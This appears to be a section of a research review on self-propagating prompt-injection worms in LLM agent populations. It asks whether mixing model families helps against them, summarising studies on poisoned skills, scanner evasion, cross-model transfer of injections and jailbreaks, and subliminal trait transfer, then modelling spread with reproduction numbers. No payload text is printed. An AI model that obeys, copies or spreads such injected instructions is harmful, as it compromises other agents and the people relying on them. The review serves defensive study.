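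### Crossing from one agent framework to another

Two studies tested whether a different agent framework stops a worm. Zhang and colleagues tested their worm on Hermes Agent, which another group developed independently of OpenClaw. Hermes scans new skills for dangerous commands and loads a skill's full contents only when the agent needs them. The scanner blocked the original worm every time. After the researchers studied Hermes and adapted the worm, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for poisoned skills on OpenClaw. Both figures are for Minimax-M2.5, so the framework accounts for the difference.

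Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, needed no adaptation to produce three-hop chains within each of three frameworks and another chain that crossed between frameworks through a shared messaging channel. The outcome may have differed because of the route, since a message in a shared channel does not have to pass a skill scanner. Zha and Wang had also designed their payloads to survive summarising and rewording.

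They report these chains as successes without giving rates, and they withheld the frameworks' names while the developers worked on fixes. In a separate comparison of models, the attack achieved 100% compliance on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Zha and Wang conclude that the weakness lies mainly in how agents save and reload files. Results from two models, neither recent, give little support to that conclusion, and the other studies found wide differences between models, which is evidence against it.

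### From test networks to large populations

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Each infected agent contacts five others per round. The clearing rate, the chance that an infected agent is cleaned in one round, is 5%, and a cleaned agent can catch the worm again. If *s* is the attack success rate and *c* the clearing rate, the infected share of the population settles at

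1 − [−ln(1 − *c*)] / ln(1 + 5*s*).

This gives an infected share of about 95% for Kimi-K2.5, with *s* at 0.40, and about 97% for Minimax-M2.5, with *s* at 0.84. Halving the success rate barely changes the result because even the more resistant population picks up infections much faster than it loses them. A clearing rate of 50% lowers the infected share to 37% for Kimi-K2.5 and 58% for Minimax-M2.5. At the average success rate, the worm dies out only if each agent has a single contact per round and the clearing rate is 50%.

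Each model's curve assumes that all 40,000 agents run that model. Another curve uses the five models' average success rate, but it treats every agent as equally susceptible, so it does not represent a population that mixes resistant and vulnerable agents. The projection assumes the worm gets a full set of attempts at every contact. Zhang and colleagues expect real outbreaks to move more slowly, since channels are busier and people may notice odd requests.

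Direct measurements in *Share-Borne AI Virus* also suggest slower growth. In 12 runs with 30 assistants each, an assistant infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others. This estimates the reproduction number, which is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects before it is cleaned, when the rest of the population is uninfected. The equivalent figure in Zhang and colleagues' projection is 21 to 32. Infections rose by only about one assistant every two time steps because clean assistants seldom opened an infected file. Still, the payload eventually reached 60 to 80% of assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

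More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69% of transmissions. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Because spread was so uneven, a company's most resistant model could do far more good in the agents whose writing is most widely read than in the same number of agents with few readers.

Payloads have so far spread less easily through public forums than through private conversations. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook and tried to develop payloads that would spread through its posts. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the payload's effect. When a post infected an agent, that agent's own posts were too weak to infect others. The researchers achieved moderate spread only on Gemini 3 Flash, with a hybrid that relied partly on conventional malware.

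They also searched the real Moltbook, using 1.4 million posts up to 18 March 2026. After removing a spam campaign, they filtered the remaining 700,000 by keyword and had a model judge the results. This left about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that looked like attempts to start a mind virus. In nearly every cluster, a few accounts had written most of the posts. The clearest case depended on seven accounts that posted in sync. Some other agents followed the instructions to repost, but activity faded soon after the seven stopped, so there was no sign that the reposts had led more agents to spread the message. An invented religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer, possibly because people took an interest in it.

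The search looked for explicit requests to copy or spread a text, so it could have missed subtler payloads. It is still the best evidence from outside the laboratory, and it suggests that by early 2026 attempts were common but chains of infection were rare or absent.

### Why a warning worked in one study and failed in another

Papadopoulos and colleagues warned each clean agent with a short paragraph in its startup file, telling it to refuse any request that asked it both to do something and to pass the request on. The warning stopped all four action payloads. The researchers then developed more than 150 new payloads over 15 generations against warned agents on Haiku 4.5, and none got past the first hop. Warned agents often persuaded the infected agent to clean its own files.

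Zhang and colleagues had much less success with written rules. They tested three sets of rules on four of their five models, taking the rules from advice that OpenClaw users share.

| Defence | Overall success of the worm |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| General caution about outside content | 55% |
| Also treat outside content as data, never as instructions | 53% |
| Also never change startup files at others' request | 37% |
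| Sandbox | 0% |

Mind viruses arrive as messages from another agent, so a warned agent can consider the request before anything changes. A poisoned skill can put its payload in the same startup file as the rules. In tests, models often gave the payload and the rules equal weight and followed whichever was more specific. Even with the strictest rules in place, poisoned skills succeeded half the time.

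This cannot be the whole explanation, because web pages still succeeded 25% of the time and direct requests 35%. The payloads also differed, since the mind viruses contained open requests to spread them, exactly as the warning described, while the worm looked like routine setup work. The worm study also did not include Haiku 4.5. Neither group tried its rules against the other's payloads, so the results cannot show how much each difference contributed.

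The sandbox worked because it runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards any changes when the session ends, so the payload never reaches the real startup file, whatever the model decides. Blocking dangerous commands stopped every harmful action, but 75% of agents still saved the payload and 70% still passed it on. OpenClaw includes a sandbox, but none of the 50 user backups and active deployments that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub had it turned on.

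A sandbox of this kind would be less suitable against payloads in an assistant's memory, since the assistant is supposed to keep its memories. *Share-Borne AI Virus* instead tested a filter that checks, before the assistant saves a memory, whether an instruction seems to come from someone other than the user. The filter caught every infected memory from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. Clearing one assistant's memory is not enough, because the next infected file it reads can infect it again.

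Zha and Wang apply a similar approach to files. While an agent can still do serious harm, their defence stops it from reloading any file that untrusted text may have altered. They tried the defence on one framework, where it blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated.

Cowpox, an earlier defence against infectious images, spreads a "cure" image that agents retrieve in preference to the harmful one. When Ma and colleagues tested it, the harmful image often still reached nearly all agents at some point, and the cure made the agents' conversations more alike. Their own defence gets variety from a single model by having each agent imagine conversations under several different personalities. If all the conversations lead to the same image and similar answers, the agent treats this as a sign of infection and removes the suspect image. This kept the share of agents ever infected to 5.47% or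 less.

### The missing experiment on mixed models

No known published experiment has released a self-propagating payload into populations that mix models in different proportions, so the central claim for model diversity has not yet been tested directly.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a single hand-off. A modified Qwen model generated half-finished work that was heading towards a prohibited action, and the researchers told agents in four other model configurations to continue it. Across 20 scenarios, those agents caused harm in 0 to 5% of ordinary tasks and in 40 to 95% of the tasks they inherited. Their rate of harm was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher when they continued the work than when someone asked them directly for the same harmful result. Agents that did not run the modified Qwen model therefore often continued its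 unsafe plan. The study did not test whether they would have passed the plan on to other agents.

*Contagion Networks* (2026) did mix models, with one agent each on GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Preferences about how to judge answers, such as favouring clear structure or good evidence, spread among the agents. Over 20 rounds, their influence on one another reached 1.30 on a measure much like a reproduction number, where values above 1 mean that influence grows. Using three model families was therefore not enough to stop a preference from spreading. However, a preference for well-structured answers is much easier to accept than an order to delete files. Each model also had its own instructions, so we cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the instructions.

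Theory also leaves open whether model diversity protects agent populations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses a worked example with invented numbers to show that two groups of agents can sustain an outbreak together even if each is too resistant to sustain one alone.

The missing experiment would not be hard to build. Researchers could take the 30-assistant networks from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, move a growing share of assistants from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT-5.6 Luna, and count infections at each step. They would need to test one payload developed against DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone and another developed against both models, to represent an attacker who prepares for the mixture. Adding Claude Sonnet 4.6 would test whether a few agents can protect their neighbours by warning them, which resistant rice plants cannot do. In the virus chain,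 it both refused the payload and warned the other agent.

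## Whether an attack on one model works on another

Researchers have already measured the transfer rate, which is how often an attack that works on one model also works on another. The result of the missing experiment on mixed models would depend most on this rate.

### How to read a transfer matrix

Researchers usually report these rates in a table called a transfer matrix. Each row stands for the model on which someone found the attacks, and each column for the model on which they replayed them. Suppose a security team tries the same 1,000 injected texts on two models. The stronger model obeys 50 of them, and the weaker one obeys 200, including the same 50.

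| Attacks found on | Replayed on the stronger model | Replayed on the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model (50 texts) | 100% | 100% |
| Weaker model (200 texts) | 25% | 100% |

This pattern, in which whatever breaks the most resistant model also breaks the weaker ones, is called nested susceptibility. Host-specific payloads are the opposite extreme, working on one model and failing on others. If all the payloads were host-specific, the 25% and the 100% at top right would both be zero.

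If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, about 10 texts would still work on both by chance. The two transfer rates would then be 20% and 5%, the same as the rates at which each model obeys injected texts in general. A transfer rate is therefore evidence of a shared weakness only when it is well above the target's ordinary attack success rate.

In an office of 100 agents where every text reaches every agent, the effect of mixing models depends on whether susceptibility is nested or host-specific. If all the agents run the stronger model, 50 texts in 1,000 each take over the whole office. If half of them switch to the weaker model and susceptibility is nested, those 50 texts still take over everyone and another 150 each take over half the office, so the switch only does harm. If payloads are host-specific, 250 texts each take over half the office but none takes over all of it. Both mixed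 offices lose an average of 12.5 agents per text, compared with five in the uniform office, but in the host-specific case the company no longer risks losing every agent at once.

### Two public competitions

Much of the evidence comes from contests in which volunteers attack AI agents for prize money. The security company Gray Swan AI ran one in March and April 2025, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. The organisers replayed a selection of the successful attacks on other models, and attacks that had worked on the more resistant models tended to work on many others.

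Models from the same developer also shared weaknesses. Attacks carried over well between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

Most successful attacks were tailored to one model and one task, but some needed only small changes to work elsewhere. One of these, a template, produced violations in 58% of the tasks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on each of Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. The three models come from different companies.

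*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed matrix from a later competition, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. All the attacks were indirect injections, planted in material such as emails or code files. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply to the user did not reveal it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

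The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks found on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where they worked 1 to 5% of the time. Attacks found on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easiest targets, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but worked 25 to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

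The figures for Opus 4.5 are even closer to full nesting than they look, because attacks do not work every time, even on the model that first obeyed them. When attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model were replayed on that same model, they succeeded only about half the time or somewhat more. An attack that beat Opus 4.5 was therefore about as reliable on many other models as a typical attack replayed on its original target.

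Some attacks also needed very little adaptation. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical versions of a single template, and the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues infer that the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions.

The competition results may exaggerate transfer, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others. Someone who starts with an easy target and refines a text until it beats Opus 4.5 ends up with a text that has already beaten several models. Attacks on Opus 4.5 would then seem to transfer widely partly because of how people developed them. There were also only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, and a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results.

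The matrix is also a year old, and its newest models, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025. Susceptibility can change quickly even within one model family. The replayed attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

### The same 630 injections on six models

The TRAP benchmark avoids the problem of reused attacks by giving every model the same fixed set. In *It's a TRAP!*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted 630 injections in copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn. An injection succeeded if the agent clicked a button or link that took it to the attacker's site. The six models included Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) and the newest, GPT-5 (August 2025).

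| Model | Injections that worked | Ordinary tasks completed | Average transfer to the other five models | Success of GPT-5's attacks on this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 89% | 82.5% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 22% | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 83% | 68.9% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 61% | 55.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 61% | 51.1% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 67% | 39.1% | 88.8% |

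Attacks that succeeded against more resistant models transferred more widely to other models. Korgul and colleagues conclude that the injections that beat the most resistant model are roughly a subset of those that beat weaker ones. An attacker could therefore develop an injection against the most resistant model and expect it to work on the rest.

Part of the asymmetry in any transfer matrix comes from differences in how many injections each model obeys. DeepSeek-R1 obeyed 273 injections and GPT-5 only 80, so at most 29% of the attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 could also have worked on GPT-5, and 26% did. DeepSeek-R1's average of 39.1% therefore shouldn't be read as a sign that the attacks that worked on it are host-specific.

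The published rates imply that 71 of the 630 injections worked on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, about twice the 35 expected by chance. Another nine worked on GPT-5 but not DeepSeek-R1, and 202 worked on DeepSeek-R1 but not GPT-5. If an office that ran GPT-5 everywhere moved half its agents to DeepSeek-R1, those agents would be safe from nine injections that used to work on them but exposed to 202 that did not.

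Llama 4 Maverick looks like a better partner, since about a quarter of GPT-5's attacks failed on it. However, it completed only 22% of ordinary tasks, so some of its apparent resistance may be an inability to use the websites well enough to carry out an attacker's instructions.

Some of the overlap probably comes from the websites rather than the models. Buttons worked far better than links on every model and accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures. If two models both fall for a prominent button, their failures will overlap even if the models have little else in common. The overlap matters just as much to a company choosing models, whatever its source, because real attackers can also choose the most effective format.

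### Payloads that work on only one family

The attacks most likely to work on only one model are strings of near-gibberish found by automated search. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, developed such strings against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried the successful ones on seven other models. The strings worked 22 to 36% of the time on three larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

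Those last three models resist most attacks, so their results alone would not show that the strings are specific to Qwen. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are better evidence because general resistance cannot easily explain them. The model followed 30% of the TRAP injections, yet strings written for a single task worked on it only 1.9% of the time, and strings meant for many tasks worked 7.7% of the time.

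Rewording shortened the chains in Zhang and colleagues' worm tests, and strings that depend on exact wording would survive it even less well. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thought Virus* that an attack using such a string usually stops at the first agent. To spread further, it would need a file or skill package to carry it unchanged. Mixing model families therefore helps most against a type of payload that agents often destroy anyway by rewording it.

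Host specificity is harder to show for payloads in ordinary language. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but not on any closed model (one whose weights are kept private). Nested susceptibility would also produce attacks like these, because Qwen was an easy target. An attack is evidence against nesting only if it works on a strong model and fails on a weak one. Nine of the TRAP injections did this, working on GPT-5 but not on DeepSeek-R1. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe their mind viruses as brittle across models, which suggests that some persuasive payloads are fairly specific too.

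Jailbreaks developed on one model can work on others, though success rates vary widely. A jailbreak is a text, usually from the user, that gets a model to produce content its developer has prohibited. *JailBound* (2026) tested jailbreaks developed on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024. They worked 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much more often on several open models outside the Qwen family. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks transferred only partially among open models, and weakly to the largest, which had 120 billion parameters. It also found, however, that attacks developed on a single open model worked at high rates on closed frontier models.

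These results suggest that attackers can sometimes use a freely available model to find attacks that beat the strongest one. If susceptibility were strictly nested, they would need access to the strongest model itself. Attacks can also transfer from stronger models to weaker ones. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, warns that weaker models face a higher risk from transferred attacks once attackers can use advanced models. However, jailbreaks and prompt injections have different aims, so the rates may not apply to agents reading each other's messages.

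### Why attacks on text transfer

Models from different developers learn from similar data to do similar jobs, so they treat many inputs alike, though their internal calculations can be quite different. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that this combination explains why some attacks transfer between models and others do not. An attack on a model's input, such as its text prompt, can work on several models, while an attack on the numbers a model uses internally usually works only on that model.

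They first prove this for a simple case. A network turns an input *x* into a list of internal numbers φ(*x*), then combines these with weights *w* to produce an output, *w* · φ(*x*). If a second network applies the same rotation to both the internal numbers and the weights, it gives exactly the same output for every input. Any change to *x* therefore has the same effect on both outputs.

If an attacker instead adds a small change δ directly to the internal numbers, the first network's output shifts by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · (*Q*δ), where *Q* is the rotation. If the rotation is random, the attack that does most harm to the first network is as likely to push the second network's output the right way as the wrong way. Its effect on the second network is typically about √(2/(π*H*)) times the size of its effect on the first, where *H* is the number of internal dimensions. With 1,000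 dimensions, that is about 2.5%.

Real models differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers that were identical except for their random starting points. Attacks that changed the images also fooled classifiers they had not been developed on, but attacks that changed a classifier's internal numbers mostly did not. In language models, they tested attacks that fed numbers directly into the model in place of words. These almost never worked on independently developed models, although the method was unstable even on the original model.

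Attacks that usually work on only one model transferred consistently among versions of a Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on three different datasets. The internal representations of these versions scored above 0.9 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical direction, while those of independently developed models scored below 0.05. A company that fine-tunes the same base model for each department therefore has models that are vulnerable to the same attacks, including attacks of this kind.

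Text attacks had much more varied results. The researchers developed them on pairs of models that can process both text and images, then tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, and attacks seemed to transfer better between models that shared a language component. Agents mostly exchange text, so attacks in their messages could transfer between models, but that isn't enough to predict how often they will. Hofer and colleagues' strings were also text but failed outside the Qwen family, probably because they exploited quirks of that family rather than the meaning of the words.

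A mixture of models might stop an infectious image, like the one in Agent Smith, more easily than an infectious text. Two earlier studies that Gupta and colleagues cite found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between models, apparently because each model converts images into internal numbers in its own way. However, Gupta and colleagues did make images transfer by attacking at the point where the language component receives them, so the protection depends on the models having different image-processing parts.

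### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is a separate reason to use different model families. In this effect, one model picks up a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

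Subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). One proposed mechanism is that some outputs are entangled inside a model, so making a certain number more likely also makes an unrelated word more likely. These links differ between models, as Weckbecker and colleagues note, so a student from another family could learn the same numbers without acquiring the trait. The mechanism does not fully explain the effect, but it explains why a shared base model would matter.

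The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model, but it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on context: in one test, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when it had none, compared with 9% before training. They did not find the effect in Llama 3.1.

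But using different model families may not be a reliable barrier. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) modified subliminal learning into an attack that worked regardless of which model produced the data and which model trained on it. The attack survived 11 defences that filter or alter the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. A company that trains its agents on other agents' output can't assume that switching families will remove hidden traits.

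All of these studies involve training. Weckbecker and colleagues tested whether a similar bias can spread through conversation alone. They arranged six agents in a chain, all running Qwen2.5-7B, and told the first to favour a number linked to a particular animal inside that model. Each agent then talked only to the next. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked every agent for its favourite animal.

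The bias reached the end of the chain but weakened at each step. On average across ten numbers linked to lions, the first agent named the animal 427 times as often as an agent that had not taken part in a conversation, and the sixth agent named it 3.1 times as often. Much of the sixth agent's increase came from simply talking about numbers, since its rate was only 2.1 times as high as after conversations about random numbers. The bias was still statistically significant in the sixth agent for three of the ten animals tested.

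The effect on more serious behaviour was small. In chains of three agents, the researchers compared numbers linked to truthful answers with numbers linked to false ones. The last agent's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed between the two by an average of 0.4 percentage points. In both experiments, the researchers controlled the first agent's standing instructions, which an outside attacker usually cannot do.

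Weckbecker and colleagues did not test a mix of models. They expect that agents on several models might come to favour the number, but only agents on the original model would acquire the linked trait. Agents on other models could then pass on the preference for the number without acquiring the trait themselves. Placing a different model in the middle of a chain would therefore keep that agent free of the trait, but might not protect the agents after it.

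### An attacker who prepares for the mixture

Transfer matrices measure what happens when an attacker replays the same text on a new model, but an attacker can also write new text for each model. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against one frontier model, then used it on six models not used in its training. It succeeded within ten tries in 22 to 95% of test cases.

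Reuse of this kind makes a mixed population much easier to attack. Suppose developing an attack on the first model takes effort *D*, and adapting it to each additional model takes a smaller effort *d*. Attacking an office with five models then takes *D* + 4*d*, not 5*D*. If *d* is a small fraction of *D*, the mixture takes little more effort to attack than a monoculture. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' diversity score would not reflect this reduction in effort, because it counts how many distinct attacks it takes to compromise a pool of models.

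The mixture still gives the attacker some extra work, either finding out which model each agent runs or trying several texts on each one. If an agent is equally likely to run any of five models and each text works on only one of them, an attacker who doesn't know which model it runs needs three attempts per agent on average, two of which fail. Each failure gives the company a chance to notice the attack, if it records suspicious messages and acts on them. Where susceptibility is nested, this advantage disappears, because a text that beats the strongest model will usually work on the others too.

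## How the mix and placement of models change an outbreak

Until someone runs an experiment on mixed models, we can estimate how much protection a mixture would give at different transfer rates by calculating the reproduction number. This is the number of agents that one infected agent infects early in an outbreak. An outbreak tends to grow if the number is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1.

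### The reproduction number for equal groups

Suppose a population has *n* groups of equal size, each on its own model, and every agent is equally likely to contact any other. Four more quantities determine how an outbreak starts:

- *k* is the number of agents that an infected agent contacts per round.
- *s* is the chance that a contact infects an agent on the same model.
- *c* is how well the payload works on other models relative to the same model, so a contact with another model succeeds with probability *c* × *s*. It is 0 for a fully host-specific payload and 1 for a payload that works equally well on every model.
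- *g* is the clearing rate, the chance that someone cleans an infected agent in a given round.

On average, *k*/*n* of an infected agent's contacts run its own model, which produces *ks*/*n* new infections per round. The other *k*(*n* − 1)/*n* contacts run different models and produce *cks*(*n* − 1)/*n* new infections. An infected agent stays infected for 1/*g* rounds on average. Adding the two kinds of infection and multiplying by the number of rounds gives the reproduction number:

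*R* = (*k* × *s* / *g*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*) / *n*

The first factor is the reproduction number of a monoculture. The second, *c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*, is the share of that number that remains after diversification. Adding models shrinks (1 − *c*)/*n* but doesn't change *c*. Going from one model to two therefore achieves half of the largest possible reduction from diversity, and going to five achieves four-fifths.

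Plant scientists have derived the same expression. Mikaberidze, McDonald and Bonhoeffer (2014), in *How to develop smarter host mixtures to control plant disease?*, modelled a field of *n* crop varieties exposed to *n* strains of disease, each specialised on one variety. In their example of a highly transmissible disease, reducing the infected share of plant tissue to 5% took nine varieties when strains could infect only their own variety, and 16 when they could partly infect the others. If a strain can sustain itself on the varieties it is not specialised on, no number of varieties eliminates it.

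The number of contacts, *k*, depends on how many messages an agent sends as well as how many colleagues it has. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, studied how false claims spread between agents under two assumptions. If every link carries a fixed amount of traffic, adding links raises the reproduction number. If each agent has a fixed message budget to divide among its colleagues, and all agents are equally susceptible, the reproduction number stays the same however dense the network is.

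Niu and colleagues tested the first case with six copies of Grok 4.3 on 36 invented tasks, each starting with one agent that held a false claim. That agent directly misled an average of 0.67 others when it had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. A third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim in every arrangement, so the number misled equalled the number of contacts times the success rate, as the formula assumes. The test was small and used only one model, and the claims were errors, not self-propagating payloads.

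### Five models against a fast worm

The worked example in the table takes two values from Zhang and colleagues' work on their worm. Their projection assumed five contacts per round (*k* = 5), and the worm succeeded 84% of the time against their weakest model, Minimax-M2.5 (*s* = 0.84). The table also assumes that the company cleans every infected agent after one round (*g* = 1).

| Number of models | No transfer (*c* = 0) | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.25 | *c* = 0.5 |
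|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.63 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 1.18 | 1.68 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 1.37 | 2.31 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.42 | 1.05 | 2.10 |

With no transfer (*c* = 0), five models are enough to make the outbreak die out. With *c* = 0.1 it takes seven, and with *c* = 0.2 it takes 22. Above *c* = 0.238, which is 1 divided by 4.2, no number of models is enough. Measured transfer is often higher. In the TRAP benchmark, average transfer to other models ranged from 39% to 82.5%. Only the near-gibberish strings found by automated search transferred between model families rarely enough for a handful of models to stop them.

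Assuming that the company cleans every infected agent after one round is optimistic. If it cleans only 5% of infected agents per round, each has an average of 20 rounds to spread the payload, and the monoculture's reproduction number rises to 84. Stopping the outbreak then takes more than 84 models even with no transfer, and no number of models is enough if *c* is above about 0.012. Doubling the clearing rate halves the reproduction number, which is the most a second model can do. Most companies would find it easier to double a low clearing rate than to find another model with no shared weaknesses.

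These figures are illustrative. The success rate comes from laboratory trials in which the worm had up to three attempts, the contact rate is an assumption, and nobody has measured *c* for this worm. At a low clearing rate, the formula also assumes that an infected agent keeps meeting clean agents for 20 rounds, but an office of 100 agents would soon run out of clean ones.

The figure of 84 also differs from the worm study's 32 because Zhang and colleagues convert growth and clearing into continuous rates before comparing them. On some of their graphs, *R*₀ means *k* × *s*, the number of new infections in a single round. At a 5% clearing rate with no transfer, the two methods give similar numbers of models needed for the outbreak to die out, 80 by their ratio and 85 by the formula here.

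Diversity looks much more useful against a slower outbreak. In the 30-assistant networks of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants infected early on each passed the payload to an average of 1.32 others when running GPT-5.6 Luna and 2.12 when running Kimi-K2.6. For GPT-5.6 Luna, moving half the assistants to a second, equally resistant model would bring the number below 1 if *c* were less than about a half. For Kimi-K2.6, it would take three models and a *c* of less than about a fifth. Each estimate comes from only 19 to 30 early infections, and a single assistant that infected 19 others raised the Kimi-K2.6 figure. Still, the estimates suggest that a mixture could stop payloads that spread through occasional shared files, even if it could do little against a worm that contacts five agents every round.

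Getting the reproduction number below 1 makes a serious outbreak less likely, but in a small population one can still happen by chance. In Niu and colleagues' simulations of 32-agent networks, at least seven agents came to repeat a false claim in 4.6% of runs when the reproduction number was 0.64 and in 19.6% when it was 1.20.

### Groups that differ in size or resistance

The formula assumes equal groups and the same transfer between every pair of models, but real populations usually meet neither assumption. An average agent might infect 1.5 others while agents on one model infect three and agents on another infect none, so the course of the outbreak depends on which model the payload reaches. The review *Mathematical epidemiology* explains that when groups differ in susceptibility, counting the infections caused by one infected individual no longer gives the reproduction number.

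Epidemiologists deal with this by using a next-generation matrix, a table that keeps the groups apart. Each entry is the average number of agents in one group that a single infected agent in another group infects before someone cleans it. For two equal groups with *k* = 5, *s* = 0.84, *c* = 0.25 and *g* = 1, the matrix is:

| | Infected agent runs model A | Infected agent runs model B |
|---|---|---|
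| New infections on model A | 2.1 | 0.525 |
| New infections on model B | 0.525 | 2.1 |

The reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, as *Complex responses to movement-based disease control* sets out. It is the factor by which infections multiply from one generation to the next once the mix of infected models has settled down. Here each column adds up to 2.625, so every infected agent causes 2.625 new infections whichever model it runs. The eigenvalue is therefore also 2.625, which matches the formula. When the columns have different totals, the eigenvalue has to be calculated from the whole matrix.

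The matrix also shows how two groups can sustain an outbreak together when neither could alone, as in Matsuoka's worked example. Suppose every infected agent infects 0.6 agents in its own group and 0.6 in the other. An outbreak confined to one group would die out because its reproduction number is 0.6, but across both groups the reproduction number is 1.2, so the outbreak grows. A company that tests each department separately could therefore conclude that all of them are safe even though a payload would spread through the office as a whole.

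### When some models are simply weaker

The formula for equal groups applies when all models are equally resistant and success depends on whether two agents share a model. If success instead depends only on the model that receives the payload, an infected agent's new infections per round equal *k* times the average success rate across the population. Zhang and colleagues' tests fit this second case well, since their worm used the same templates on all five models.

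The worm's success rate averaged 62.8% across the five models. With five contacts per round, an equal mixture of the models produces 3.14 new infections per infected agent per round, which is the average of the five models' individual rates. A population that ran only the most resistant model, Kimi-K2.5, would produce 2.0, and one that ran only the least resistant would produce 4.2. A company that could run Kimi-K2.5 on every agent would therefore slow this worm more that way than by mixing models.

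Mikaberidze and colleagues found the same for crops. When a single strain attacks varieties that differ only in how well they resist it, disease falls linearly as the share of the more resistant variety rises, so planting only that variety is best. They cite a barley mildew experiment that showed this pattern. A mixture did better than either variety alone only when there were at least two strains and each was better at infecting a different variety.

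None of the five models could stop the worm in this calculation, because its average success rate would have to fall below 20% even with cleaning every round. Adding a model that the worm cannot infect would help, as vaccination does. *Optimal Vaccination Strategies for an Heterogeneous SIS Model* (Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt, 2025) restates the classical rule that an infection declines once the share of individuals able to catch it falls below 1/*R*. Half of the population would need to run the immune model if the rest ran Kimi-K2.5. That share would be 76% if the rest ran Minimax-M2.5, which is close to the share of resistant rows in Yunnan's mixed rice fields. With only 5% of infected agents cleaned per round, both shares rise to at least 97.5%.

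Models can also differ in how often an infected agent passes the payload on. According to *Modeling complex systems* (2021), differences in infectiousness don't change an epidemic in a large population if the average stays the same and infectiousness is unrelated to susceptibility. The two are probably related among agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the models that were easiest to infect also copied the payload into new files more often.

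Suppose half the agents succumb to 80% of contacts, while the other half succumb to 40% and pass the payload on half as often as the first group. With five contacts per round, multiplying average susceptibility by the average rate of passing the payload on gives a growth factor of 2.25. The true figure is 2.5, because the agents most likely to catch the payload also spread it most.

### How variation changes the final size

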